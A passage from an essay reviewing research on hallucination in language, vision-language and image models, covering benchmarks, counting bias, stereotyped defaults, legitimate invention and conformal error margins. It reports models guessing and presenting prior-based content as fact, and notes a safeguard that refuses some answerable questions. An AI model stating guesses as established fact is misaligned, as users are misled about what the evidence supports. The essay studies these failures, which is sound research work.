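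Suzuki and colleagues count a blank reply as a hallucination unless it is an acceptable answer. Under the three-part definition, by contrast, a program that memorises only correct answers never hallucinates, because it leaves every undetermined question unanswered. This holds however little data it has, though more data make it more useful.

### How often current models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested models' knowledge and whether they abstain when they lack it, using 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Their company, Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, has since removed questions that had become too easy, and the current version has 3,000. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

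Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its release in November 2026. The other rates below come from Artificial Analysis' late October results and its current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
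| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test overall, with 79% of its answers correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% it did not get right, is therefore roughly 57%. Even the model that knows the most guesses on more than half of what it doesn't know. The very small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of only 8%, so a low rate does not indicate broad knowledge.

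A user may care more about how often a model is right when it answers. For Claude Fable 5.2, that is 79 out of 91 answers, or 87%. A model that knew the answers to only half of 100 questions, but guessed on just a tenth of the rest, would be right in 50 out of 55 answers, or 91%, even if all its guesses were wrong.

The rate also differs from the hallucination rate under the three-part definition, because the test counts an unlabelled lucky guess as correct. Some of the wrong answers may come from false training text or faulty recall rather than guessing.

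A model can guess less often without losing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no drop in accuracy. Those figures come from the older set of questions, so the later 59% does not show that guessing has increased again. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

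The company's main ranking now gives some credit for abstaining. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the overall score, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. If a model answers half the questions correctly and abstains on the rest, answering one more raises its expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, although other parts of the ranking, such as the physics test CritPt, still give no credit for abstaining.

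### Where the comparison with a measurement breaks down

In the notation of inverse problems, the state of the world is x, the training text is y, and the forward model F is everything that affects what people write and publish and what developers collect. An engineer can blur a reconstructed 8 and compare it with the photograph, but nobody knows F for training text, so there is no similar way to check whether "14 May" would have led to the text that exists.

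Without F, it is also hard to know what to infer when information is missing from the training data. If there is no mention of the composer winning a Nobel Prize, the composer almost certainly did not win one, because people would have written about it. But if the composer's birthday is missing, we can infer almost nothing about the date. Telling these cases apart requires some idea of what people tend to write down.

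Random noise in a camera averages out over many photographs, but people copy false claims from one another, so a thousand pages with the same wrong date may amount to one mistaken measurement. Kalai and colleagues leave such errors out of their theorem and note that models can reproduce them. We can't treat every sentence as a premise, because two contradictory sentences would leave the feasible set empty. We have to treat the training text as a collection of fallible reports, and judging how far to trust each one again requires F.

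Evidence and prior are also harder to separate. When a model restores a blurred photograph, the photograph is the evidence and the training images supply the prior, but when a language model answers from memory, its training text supplies both. If a model has read nothing about a composer called Giulia Rossi, it may still infer from other people's names that she is probably Italian. What it learned from those names could count as weak evidence about her or as a prior about people in general, and there is no equivalent here of the exact split available for a linear forward model.

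Models also make errors when they have sufficient evidence. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models to choose between two similar scientists after reading a description that ruled one of them out. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. Eight model configurations had error rates from 2.5% to 37.2% over 2,925 questions. Many errors occurred even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. In these cases, the description and the training data together determined the answer, so the models violated agreement. A larger or better-trained model could avoid such mistakes.

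If the training text leaves all 365 dates possible for a composer's birthday, no amount of computing power will recover the right one. This is where the comparison with a blurred photograph holds best. In both cases the remedy is another measurement, which for a language model usually means searching for a document that gives the date. Kalai and colleagues warn that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing a date when the search finds nothing.

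## What must an image description, or an image made from a prompt, be faithful to?

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, and can describe a photograph or answer questions about it. The photograph is then the evidence, as a retrieved document is when a language model answers from it. The feasible set contains every scene that could have produced the photograph. A description fails if it contradicts the photograph, for example by calling a blue shirt green, or if it is more specific than the photograph permits.

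### Descriptions that are too specific

Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, had annotators mark hallucinations in 20,000 answers to questions about photographs. Under their rules, text is a hallucination if it is inaccurate or "more specific than it should be". Annotators should mark "This is a beach in Thailand" if the photograph shows a generic tropical beach, but accept "This is a street in Paris" if it shows a street with the Eiffel Tower in the background.

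Both captions add a place name, but the feasible sets differ. Beaches in Thailand, the Philippines and Mexico can look alike, so scenes from several countries fit the first photograph. The Thailand caption would therefore count as a hallucination even if it were true, like the unlabelled 8. Nearly every street with the Eiffel Tower behind it is in Paris, but there are exceptions, such as Las Vegas, which has a half-size replica. Applying the rule therefore takes background knowledge and a little tolerance for exceptions.

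The same reasoning applies to people and businesses. Annotators should mark "teacher" in "The man is a teacher" unless, for instance, he is standing in front of a class. They should mark "Mexican" in a description of a restaurant if nothing in view, including the food, points to Mexico. But annotators ignore omissions, so a model can always make a caption safer by making it vaguer. The caption "A beach" is as faithful as a detailed description of the same beach but much less useful.

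The rules are less clear about hedged claims. The paper calls expressions of uncertainty desirable, which suggests that "possibly Thailand" should pass. But the guide tells annotators to exempt only the word "possibly" and judge the claim it qualifies, so they would still mark "Thailand". Under the three-part definition, the hedged caption is acceptable if the task allows guesses, because it discloses the guess. A caption that puts a dog on an empty beach is unacceptable even when hedged, because the photograph rules the dog out. The annotation scheme has labels for inventions, wrong descriptions, misread text and miscounts, but none that separates contradicted claims from undetermined ones.

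A model can also treat a question as undetermined when the picture determines the answer. In *FaithSCAN*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show a model a picture of a girl without earrings and ask what colour her earrings are. The model replies that they "are not visible", which implies that she is wearing some. Tong and colleagues class the reply as unfaithful.

### Using errors that people wrote

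Most hallucination benchmarks consist of outputs from particular models, so they become dated as newer models appear. Mickus and colleagues tested whether people could write the errors instead. Writers composed 400 answers in Chinese, English, French and Italian, each with one deliberate mistake, and these were translated into the other three languages to make 1,600. The other 18,400 answers came from five vision-language models. Many of the photographs and questions, including pictures of three-legged cats, were chosen to provoke errors.

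Three people annotated almost every answer. Their agreement score on whether an answer contained any hallucination was 0.57 for the human-written answers and 0.41 for randomly chosen model outputs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So even with written rules, people often disagree about what a photograph supports.

Detecting the errors automatically was even harder. One detector, which uses a model's internal signals, found 85% of the text that annotators had marked in the human-written answers, but they had marked only 26% of the text it flagged. The human-written answers did work as a substitute for model outputs. When ten models acted as judges, their scores on the human-written answers had correlations of 0.71 to 0.92 with their scores on the outputs of each of the five models.

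### When expectation outweighs the picture

A model that has learned that dogs have four legs can describe a picture of a five-legged dog as showing four legs. Researchers often call this a language prior, because much of the knowledge comes from text. It is hard to detect on ordinary photographs because the expected answer is usually correct.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) separated the two with 554 pairs of generated images. One image in each pair is normal and the other shows an unusual number of some part, such as four ears on a rabbit. The researchers checked by hand that the altered part was fully visible. An earlier test, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), used a similar design with 91 animals, each with one extra leg.

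Sixteen models answered 91.6% of multiple-choice questions correctly on the normal images but only 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Of the models' errors on altered images, 77% gave the normal count, whereas errors from simply being bad at counting would have been spread over various numbers. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal images, 96.9%, but fell to 47.5% on altered ones. The models gave the normal count for about two thirds of the images with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added.

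A strong prior does not justify these answers. Suppose only one dog picture in a million shows five legs, but a clear view of five legs is a billion times more likely if the dog has five than if it has four. By Bayes' theorem, the odds are then 1,000 to 1 in favour of five. A model that still answers "four" gives the picture too little weight and breaks agreement.

Replacing the animal's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference. The expectation must therefore come mainly from recognising the animal in the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues tried four ways of weakening it:

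| Change | Models tested | Average gain on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Warn that some images have unrealistic counts | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | 3.8 points |
| Increase the model's internal attention to the parts | 14 | 3.3 points |

The last change adds no information to the picture, so the models had not used some of the evidence they were given. But all four gains are small. The two commercial models, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were not the strongest available in late 2026, and both answered without reasoning, so the results may understate what the best systems can do.

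### Checking the steps as well as the answer

A model can misread a picture and still answer correctly, so *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) examines the written reasoning of vision-language models. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, divided each chain of reasoning into perception steps, which describe the image, and reasoning steps, which draw conclusions. It then judged whether each perception step matched the image. The unfaithful perception rate is the share of perception steps that did not match.

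The researchers also tried to repair the errors. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, looked for the first unfaithful step. The original model then rewrote that step, with up to three attempts, before continuing. The next table gives the results for two models with 7 billion parameters.

| Model and test | Unfaithful perception rate, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
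| ThinkLite-VL, MMEvalPro | 13.4%, 4.8% | 78.7%, 82.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL, HallusionBench | 22.0%, 7.9% | 55.3%, 64.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL, MMVP | 8.4%, 1.7% | 35.0%, 39.7% |
| OpenVLThinker, MMVP | 11.8%, 2.3% | 50.7%, 47.7% |

ThinkLite-VL had its lowest rate of unfaithful steps on MMVP, where it also gave the fewest correct answers. In the last row, the descriptions improved while the answers got slightly worse. Both results show that a model can describe a picture accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. Uppaal and colleagues also give examples of a model reaching the right answer after describing something that is not there.

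The improvement in faithfulness is probably smaller than the table shows. The model that found the errors and the model that scored the result are closely related, so they may miss the same errors. The scoring model's counts of unfaithful steps also correlated only moderately with human counts (0.69). When ThinkLite-VL had to find its own errors on MMVP, its rate of unfaithful steps fell only from 8.4% to 6.5%.

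### What a prompt determines

For a text-to-image model, the prompt is the evidence. The feasible set for "a red car on a street" contains every picture of a red car on a street. The colour is the same in all of them, but the make, the weather and the city vary. A picture of a red hatchback on a rainy street in Lisbon agrees with the prompt, but a picture of a blue car or of a red car in a field does not.

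A photograph shows a real scene and a scan shows a real patient, but a prompt usually doesn't describe a particular real scene. If the person who typed it had no particular car in mind, the picture cannot get the make wrong. Going beyond the evidence is a fault in a caption because a caption can leave out details the evidence doesn't settle, such as the country. A realistic picture has to go beyond the prompt, since it must give the car some shape and the street some weather.

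Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, propose a stricter definition that counts any object, attribute or relation the prompt does not call for as a hallucination, such as oranges in "a bowl of apples" or a leash in "a man and a dog". The rule is workable for objects, because a model can leave out the oranges, but every picture of a doctor must include attributes the prompt does not call for, such as the doctor's clothes, and so would count as a hallucination. Many of their examples concern patterns across pictures, such as a model consistently drawing doctors as men, which a single picture cannot reveal.

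A prompt can also determine more than it states. "A pope" does not mention gender, but every pope has been a man, so a reader who knows this will expect a man unless the context is fictional. Readers use the same kind of background knowledge to place the Eiffel Tower in Paris. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) reports that methods for making generated people more diverse often ignore such context and produce implausible pictures for historically or culturally specific prompts.

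### How tests measure agreement with a prompt

The usual test turns the prompt into questions and has a vision-language model answer them from the picture. *TIFA* (2023) helped establish this approach with 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions. For the red car, the questions could be:

1. Is there a car?
2. What colour is it?
3. Is it on a street?

GenEval 2, a newer benchmark, also breaks prompts into simple questions. *EPIC* (2026) prefers it to the original GenEval, which has become too easy and whose automatic checker is now unreliable. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports GenEval 2 results as both arithmetic and geometric means. The geometric mean drops more when a picture gets one thing wrong. If the three answers about the car score 1, 1 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.70 and the geometric mean is 0.46.

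The model that answers the questions can make mistakes too. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), automatic and human judgments agreed on 348 of 365 pass-or-fail questions, or 95.3%. On 117 questions that required closer inspection, agreement was 68.4% when the model answered directly and 91.5% when it had to base its answer on evidence from the picture. Given the results on counting, a model that answers directly could easily pass a picture of a four-legged dog when the prompt asked for one with five legs.

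These tests do not measure how a model handles attributes the prompt leaves open. *UniGenBench++* (2025) explicitly requires every test point to follow from the prompt. No question covers the car's make, so a model that draws the same make every time loses no points. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* separately checks for this kind of habit with four yes-or-no questions about visual styles the user did not request.

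### What default choices reveal

To see how a model fills in open attributes, researchers give it the same prompt many times. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultShift*, did this with 14 pairs of models, each consisting of a slower model and a faster replacement. Both models in a pair might draw perfectly good cars but favour different colours. The researchers measured the difference by total variation distance,

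½ Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|,

where P(k) and Q(k) are the shares of pictures in which the two models use colour k. If one model makes half its cars grey and the other makes a fifth of them grey and the rest of the difference red, the distance is 0.3. After a correction for random variation, the average distances across 48 kinds of object ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. Naming a colour in the prompt reduced them by 74% to 90% in the five pairs tested.

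In the notation used for scans, the model draws from p(β | α), where α is what the prompt fixes and β is everything else. Repeated pictures from one prompt therefore directly show the model's prior for the details the prompt leaves open. Filling in those details from the prior does not make any single picture unfaithful, but someone who uses a thousand of the pictures to estimate how common grey cars are, or to train another model, is treating the prior as evidence about the world.

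The prior comes largely from the training images. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) compared the attributes in one model's pictures with those in its training data and found a correlation of 0.85. Several models drew mostly wooden tables and passenger planes by default, although some could draw glass tables and military planes on request. Defaults do not always match the training data, since flying birds were fairly common in the training images but the model rarely drew them unprompted.

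An image model's defaults reflect how it generates pictures as well as what it learned. Image models have a guidance setting that pushes each picture closer to the prompt. When Teotia and colleagues raised it from 2.0 to 7.5 in one model, the model's score for following explicit requests rose from 0.261 to 0.315, while its score for variety in open attributes fell from 0.839 to 0.802.

A model's strong defaults can make it draw pictures that contradict the prompt. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes: one that leaves an attribute open, one that requests a stereotype and one that requests its opposite. With the attribute open, the model Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of pictures and the opposite in 5%. In scenes where it drew the stereotype all three times with the attribute open, it followed 97% of requests for the stereotype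 but only 54% of requests for the opposite. It drew the stereotype in 31% of the pictures that should have shown the opposite. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every picture the researchers sampled.

These rates do not apply to prompts in general, because Dai and colleagues kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 scenes in which Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype. They do show that an alignment score is a poor measure of a model's defaults. On the prompts that left the attribute open, GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6% of its pictures but also had the highest stereotype score of the four models tested.

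Correcting a default requires knowing which default the model is using. Dai and colleagues tried rewriting the prompts and adjusting the model's internal representation of them. The best versions raised a combined score for bias and alignment by up to 9.5 points when the researchers supplied the relevant stereotype, but the gain was at most 2.9 points when the system had to look the stereotype up in a database.

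## When is invention legitimate?

Someone who asks for a picture of a red car leaves the make open, and the model has to draw some make. An accelerated scan can leave a patch of brain just as open, but a radiologist doesn't want the model to draw whatever it likes there. If the evidence leaves a detail undetermined, a model can invent it without contradicting anything, but that alone does not make the invention acceptable. An invented detail is legitimate if it meets three conditions, which apply agreement, permission and disclosure to a single detail:

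1. The evidence leaves the detail open.
2. The task permits the model to fill it in.
3. Nothing leads the user to take it for fact.

### Testing each condition

A detail is open if it could be different while the evidence stayed the same. Whether it is open therefore depends on which evidence counts. For example, a scratch may hide an actor's hand in one print of a film while another print shows it clearly. How the hand looks is open for a program that has only the scratched print, but not for a restorer who has both.

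Whether invention is legitimate depends on the purpose of the output, and it can differ between details of the same work. A commenter on the newsletter thezvi imagines writing historical fiction and wanting to hear that a soldier can't reload a musket lying down, but not that the Duke of Wellington was at the other end of the field. For this writer, the story has to match the historical record about muskets but not about Wellington's position. What counts as evidence therefore depends partly on the task.

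An invention can meet the third condition without a label. In its published principles for its Claude models, Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own claims. A persuasive essay written on request is performative, so it is not a lie. A model may also explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the framework clear. Nor does a novel need to mark what it invents under Anthropic's definition of deception, which is trying to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening.

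However, the context that identifies an image as altered can get lost. EUscreen's *The archival wishing list* (2026), a set of symposium slides, lists AI-generated material already in a broadcast archive, including real images altered for entertainment or humour and identified as such only by a voice-over. Someone who later copies a still from the archive won't hear that voice-over.

### Three kinds of generated detail

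Qiu distinguishes three things that people call hallucination in images:

- plausible completion that suits the task
- detail that comes mainly from the prior and that the measurement cannot identify, honestly shown as uncertain
- confident content at odds with the measurement or the application

Qiu objects mainly to confident content of the last kind, but also to unidentifiable detail when someone presents it as recovered fact. In the second case, the problem is the presentation, and a calculation shows the harm it can do.

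Suppose 10% of patients like this one have a lesion at a spot that the scan failed to measure. The model draws healthy tissue there, because healthy tissue is more common in its training images. A doctor takes the picture for a real measurement, of a kind that misses only 5% of lesions and never shows a false one. By Bayes' theorem, the doctor lowers the probability of a lesion to

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.6%.

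The right figure is still 10%, because the picture contains no information about that spot. The doctor has counted the rarity of lesions twice, once as background knowledge and once through the model's prior. If the hospital had marked the spot as filled in, the doctor would have stayed at 10%, even though the tissue in the picture would look the same.

Qiu's last category includes both outputs that contradict the measurement, like the 1 drawn from the blurred digit, and outputs that go against the application, like the guess the bank did not want. The three conditions treat these as separate faults.

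### Guesses passed off as evidence

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) treats hallucination in language models as a classification error made at the moment of output. Some of what a model writes rests on evidence, such as a supplied text or an explicit calculation, and some comes only from the prior it learned in training. Hintsanen regards both as necessary. Hallucination occurs when a system releases content from the prior as if evidence backed it.

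The proposed remedy is to check the support for an answer before releasing it. The system computes a support deficit,

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3,

where A is the share of three sampled answers that agree, P is the overlap between the answers to the original question and to a reworded one, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The system withholds the answer if S is above 0.55. Suppose two of three answers agree (A = 0.67) and P is 0.5. If C is 0.3, then S is 0.51 and the system answers. If no text was supplied, C is 0, S rises to 0.61 and the system abstains.

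A combined version also instructs the model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, and abstains if either the model declines or the score is too high. Hintsanen tested it on 50 questions, ten in each of five groups. In the first group, the supplied text contained the answer. In the other four, the text was missing or unhelpful, two sources conflicted, the text was on topic but lacked the answer, or the prompt included an instruction to answer an unanswerable question confidently. The table gives the share of questions on which each system hallucinated.

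| Model | No safeguard | Instruction only | Score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The combined system acted correctly on 96% to 98% of the questions, but abstaining every time would have been correct on 80%. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, adding the score did not improve on the instruction alone, and the combined system still refused one of the ten answerable questions. The score was more useful on a separate set of 100 questions with no supplied text, where GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62 with the instruction alone but on all 100 with both safeguards.

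The score did badly when sources conflicted. Used alone, it let GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer seven of the ten questions in that group. The models picked one source and consistently repeated its answer in the source's words, so all three signals looked good. The formula also has a more basic weakness, because it passes a model that gives the same answer in the same words every time, even with no source. Such a model has A = P = 1, so S = 0.33, which is enough to pass.

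The experiment is small, uses old models and needs about 22 model calls per question, so it is weak evidence for the design. The account behind the design is more persuasive and closely matches the third condition. But the account leaves out permission, since the system can only answer or abstain. A story written from a two-line premise would share few words with its source and vary from sample to sample, so the system would probably block it.

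### Does imagination require hallucination?

If models invented stories and false facts by the same tendency, it might be impossible to have one without the other. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, tested this with Whiteboard, a benchmark that scores imagination and hallucination on the same response. Its 80 shared prompts come from eight families of tasks:

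- finding unusual uses for an ordinary object
- naming real objects that have several given properties
- solving a practical problem with a fixed list of tools
- forming hypotheses from a closed set of evidence
- working out the consequences of one impossible premise
- writing a story from a fact sheet
- writing a program without certain standard techniques
- drawing an analogy between two systems

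Each prompt limits what the model may invent. A fixed procedure, with no language model as judge, computes the scores from signals such as how rare an answer is and whether it uses a tool that isn't on the list. Three scores measure imagination. The raw score combines the signals directly. The gated score multiplies the raw score by a support value between 0 and 1, so a response with a raw score of 0.8 and support of 0.25 gets 0.2. The residual score then subtracts a multiple of the hallucination score.

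A study of 79 models compared seven kinds of imagination with nine kinds of hallucination under each method, which gave 189 correlations. Only 23 passed all the statistical controls, and 22 of those were negative. For example, models that scored higher on inventive storytelling tended to add fewer unsupported details, with a correlation of −0.60 on the raw scores. The pattern also held within single prompts, with negative correlations in all 55 that had enough variation and a median of −0.63.

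Tang and colleagues call imagination the "antidote" to hallucination, but their study doesn't show that imagination prevents it. Their scoring creates some of the negative correlation between the two, because unsupported content can directly lower the imagination score. The strongest correlation, −0.81 between good analogies and facts wrongly carried over from one system to the other, comes from the residual scores, but the same pair did not pass the controls on the raw scores. When two people rated the outputs, the correlation between their imagination and hallucination ratings was only −0.14, with a margin of error that included zero. Still, the study gives little support to the fear that more inventive models must hallucinate more.

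Two responses illustrate the distinction the benchmark is meant to capture. One model was given the premise that every cup remembers the last drink poured into it, and wrote that people stop sharing cups and baristas check a cup's memory before refilling it. Another was given the premise that footsteps leave a faint glow for one minute, and described floors designed to adjust the glow and security systems that detect it. Both prompts forbade any further magic. Both responses got the best score for imagination, but the second also got the worst score for violating the logic of its premise, because the premise did not provide for machines that detect or adjust the glow.

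The distinction is sound, but the verdict is debatable. Ordinary cameras record light, so a security system can detect a visible glow without extra magic. But the premise about cups doesn't establish that anyone can read a cup's memories. People can disagree about what a premise allows even when it is written down.

The human raters accepted only about a fifth of the unsupported content as permitted. The share stayed between 18.7% and 22.8% across all kinds of content, so knowing that something is an invented name or a false analogy is little help in judging whether the task allowed it.

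*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) measured how methods for reducing hallucination affect creativity. When models drafted a story, wrote questions to check it and then revised it, the variety of their wording rose by about 5% to 8% in two Llama models. A method that subtracts the predictions of a model's early layers from those of its later ones lowered variety by up to 8%. Looking up documents had no consistent effect on programming tasks. Variety of wording is a crude measure of creativity, but the results suggest that the effect of reducing hallucination on creativity depends on the method.

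A false claim can also become useful when someone treats it as a hypothesis. *Crossing the Chasm from LLM Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction* (Galitsky, 2026) describes an engineer who asked a model whether a chemical reactor could regulate its temperature without external control. The model's answer, that hot spots moving along the catalyst would stabilise the reactor, had no basis in reactor theory. The engineer tested the idea against physical limits. The mechanism failed, but the analysis led to a feasible design with a graded catalyst and heat-conducting inserts.

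The original reply was still a hallucination, because the model stated its idea as fact. The example also doesn't show that the false claim was necessary. Galitsky's formal version of the problem lists the graded catalyst and the inserts among the candidate features from the start, so the search would find the same design even if the false mechanism were deleted. If the model had offered its idea as speculation, the engineer would have had just as much to work with.

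### One missing detail in four settings

Suppose a woman falls down some stairs, and the evidence does not show whether she has broken her wrist.

Suppose scratches on an old film hide an actress's wrist in one scene, so restorers can't tell whether she wears a bandage. If no other print survives, the evidence doesn't determine the answer. A distributor who wants a watchable copy may let a model paint a bare wrist, as long as viewers can learn that the restorers added it. Archives have a stricter task. The *Code of Ethics* (1998) of FIAF, the international federation of film archives, which replaced the code in 2025, asked archives to pass on each film as the "truest possible representation of the work of its creators". Under that rule, an archive could include the painted wrist in a viewing copy, but that copy could not replace the damaged original as the record of the film.

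If the bandage is visible and the model removes it, the output fails the first condition, even with permission. Landymore (2026), in *David Fincher's New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI*, reports that Fincher used generative AI to tidy the composition of shots in a new restoration of his 1995 film *Se7en*. A director may revise his own film, but the original frames determine how he composed the shots in 1995, so the result is a revision rather than a recovery. Recreating lost scenes is different because no frames survive for the new ones to contradict. PYMNTS's *Hollywood's Classics Get an AI Upgrade* gives the example of an AI project to recreate lost scenes from *The Magnificent Ambersons*. Such scenes can be legitimate if presented as a modern reconstruction, but not as rediscovered footage.

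A medical scan may lack the data needed to distinguish a hairline fracture from intact bone. As in the film, the evidence does not determine the missing detail, but the radiologist ordered the scan to find out whether the bone is broken. A guess from the prior cannot answer that, so it is not legitimate in the diagnostic image. Qiu similarly notes that generated detail may suit visual media but be unsuitable for medicine, measurement or the preservation of evidence.

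If a prompt for a short story says only that a woman falls, the model may write that she breaks her wrist or that she is unhurt, and readers who know they are reading fiction will not take either version as fact. But if the prompt says that she gets up unhurt, a broken wrist contradicts it, no matter how good the story is.

Suppose a news article says that a minister fell and went to hospital, without naming an injury. The article leaves open whether she broke her wrist, but a summary shouldn't say that she did, because its reader wants to know what the article reports. Adding "probably" would meet the third condition but still fail the second. Like a caption, the summary can leave the detail out.

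### Is permission only a matter of convention?

The evidence leaves the wrist equally undetermined in all four settings, yet the verdicts differ. One objection is that permission is just convention, and conventions differ among users. Piwoński (2026), in *Kolejny głośny film z problemami po ujawnieniu użycia AI*, a Polish news report, describes such a dispute over Ava DuVernay's documentary *14th*. The film uses AI to make Black Americans in photographs from the years after slavery blink and smile, and some viewers disliked it. One viewer may accept the smile as dramatization while another expects a documentary to add nothing to its sources. If legitimacy depends on such expectations, "faithful" could come to mean whatever an audience will tolerate.

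Convention governs only part of the test. A photograph does not determine whether its subject smiled a moment later, whatever the audience thinks of the film. Researchers can also find out by asking viewers whether they take the smile for a historical fact.

People can also write their conventions down. Liu and colleagues concede that choosing which source should prevail may be subjective, but they point out that every hallucination test already depends on such a choice, and they ask test designers to state it. FIAP (2025), the international federation of photographic art, has a written rule for certain competitions that allows AI editing only if the changes are based exclusively on pixel data already captured. Taken strictly, this excludes any program that fills in detail learned from other photographs. Another competition could write a looser rule, and entrants and judges would still know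 which rule applied.

Where nobody has stated a rule about invention, a developer has to choose a default. Omitting a guess the user wanted is easier to correct than including an unmarked one, because the user can ask for a missing guess but has no reason to question a detail that isn't marked as invented. This favours leaving invented details out, or at least marking them, whenever someone might rely on them.

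It is harder to decide whose permission counts. DuVernay could permit the smiles and the audience could understand them, but the people in the photographs had no say. The three conditions keep users from mistaking invention for evidence, but they don't settle what anyone owes to the people depicted.

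## How can a system show which parts it invented?

When a task allows invention but someone might take the result for fact, the system should mark the parts it invented. A summarizer can put "possibly" before the cause it gives for a revenue increase, and a system that reconstructs brain scans can shade the area the scanner skipped. Each mark should apply to a particular part and show how far to trust it. A general warning that the output may contain errors is much less useful because users still have to work out which parts to doubt.

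### What a stated probability should mean

Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. If a program marks 1,000 spots on various scans as "90% likely to be right", about 900 of them should be right. Checking this requires cases with known answers.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose again that 10% of patients have a lesion at a spot the scan didn't measure. A program that draws healthy tissue for everyone and marks it "90% likely to be right" is perfectly calibrated, but its marks are identical for patients with lesions and those without. Good marks also give high probabilities to the parts that usually turn out right and low ones to the rest.

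Full disclosure would also include the fact that this 90% comes from the prior, not the scan. Most available methods supply only the probability.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of attaching error margins to any model's output, using examples with known answers. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues point out that it needs no retraining and that its guarantee holds for a finite number of examples. With 99 calibration images and an accepted error rate of 10%, it can work like this:

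1. Collect 99 sharp images that played no part in training the model.
2. Blur each one, have the model restore it, and record an error score. Here the score is the largest difference between the restored and the true brightness at any pixel.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 12, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.
4. Restore a new image and report every pixel with a margin of 12 either way.

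The margins contain the whole true image with a probability of at least 90%. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The probability that its rank is 90 or lower, which puts the score at or below the threshold, is therefore 90/100. For n calibration images and an error rate α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This rank cannot exceed n, so an error rate of 10% requires at least nine calibration images.

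This argument holds even if the model is poor. A poor model makes larger errors on the calibration images, so it gets wider margins.

The 90% is an average over images, so the rate can be much lower for some kinds of image. Suppose four fifths of a hospital's patients have ordinary brains and one fifth have had brain surgery. Margins that hold for 98% of the first group and only 58% of the second still hold for 90% overall. A surgeon therefore can't take 90% as the probability that the margins hold for a particular patient. Frequentist-Bayes, the protocol of Carzon and colleagues, aims for the stricter guarantee that the stated rate holds for every true value.

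The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. For any one set of 99 images, the long-run share of new images within the margins will usually be between 84% and 95%. The guarantee holds only if new scans come from the same source as the calibration images. If the hospital buys a noisier scanner, they no longer do, and the margins may be far too narrow.

Valid margins can also be too wide to be useful. *Self-supervised Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Problems*, a 2025 paper on restoring images, points out that infinitely many regions satisfy the guarantee, and that with a badly chosen error score they can cover most of the possible images. A single margin of 12 is crude because it is as wide in a clear sky as in a face the model had to invent.

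### Masks that separate trusted from doubtful pixels

A more adaptive approach is to have the model restore the same picture many times and measure how much each pixel varies. *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models* (Adame, Csillag and Goedert, 2025) turns such a measurement into a mask. The mask marks a pixel as trusted if its variation is at most a threshold t, which conformal calibration sets.

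For each calibration image, they find the largest error at any trusted pixel, on a scale from 0 to 3. They then choose the largest t for which

(sum of these errors) / (n + 1) + 3 / (n + 1) ≤ α.

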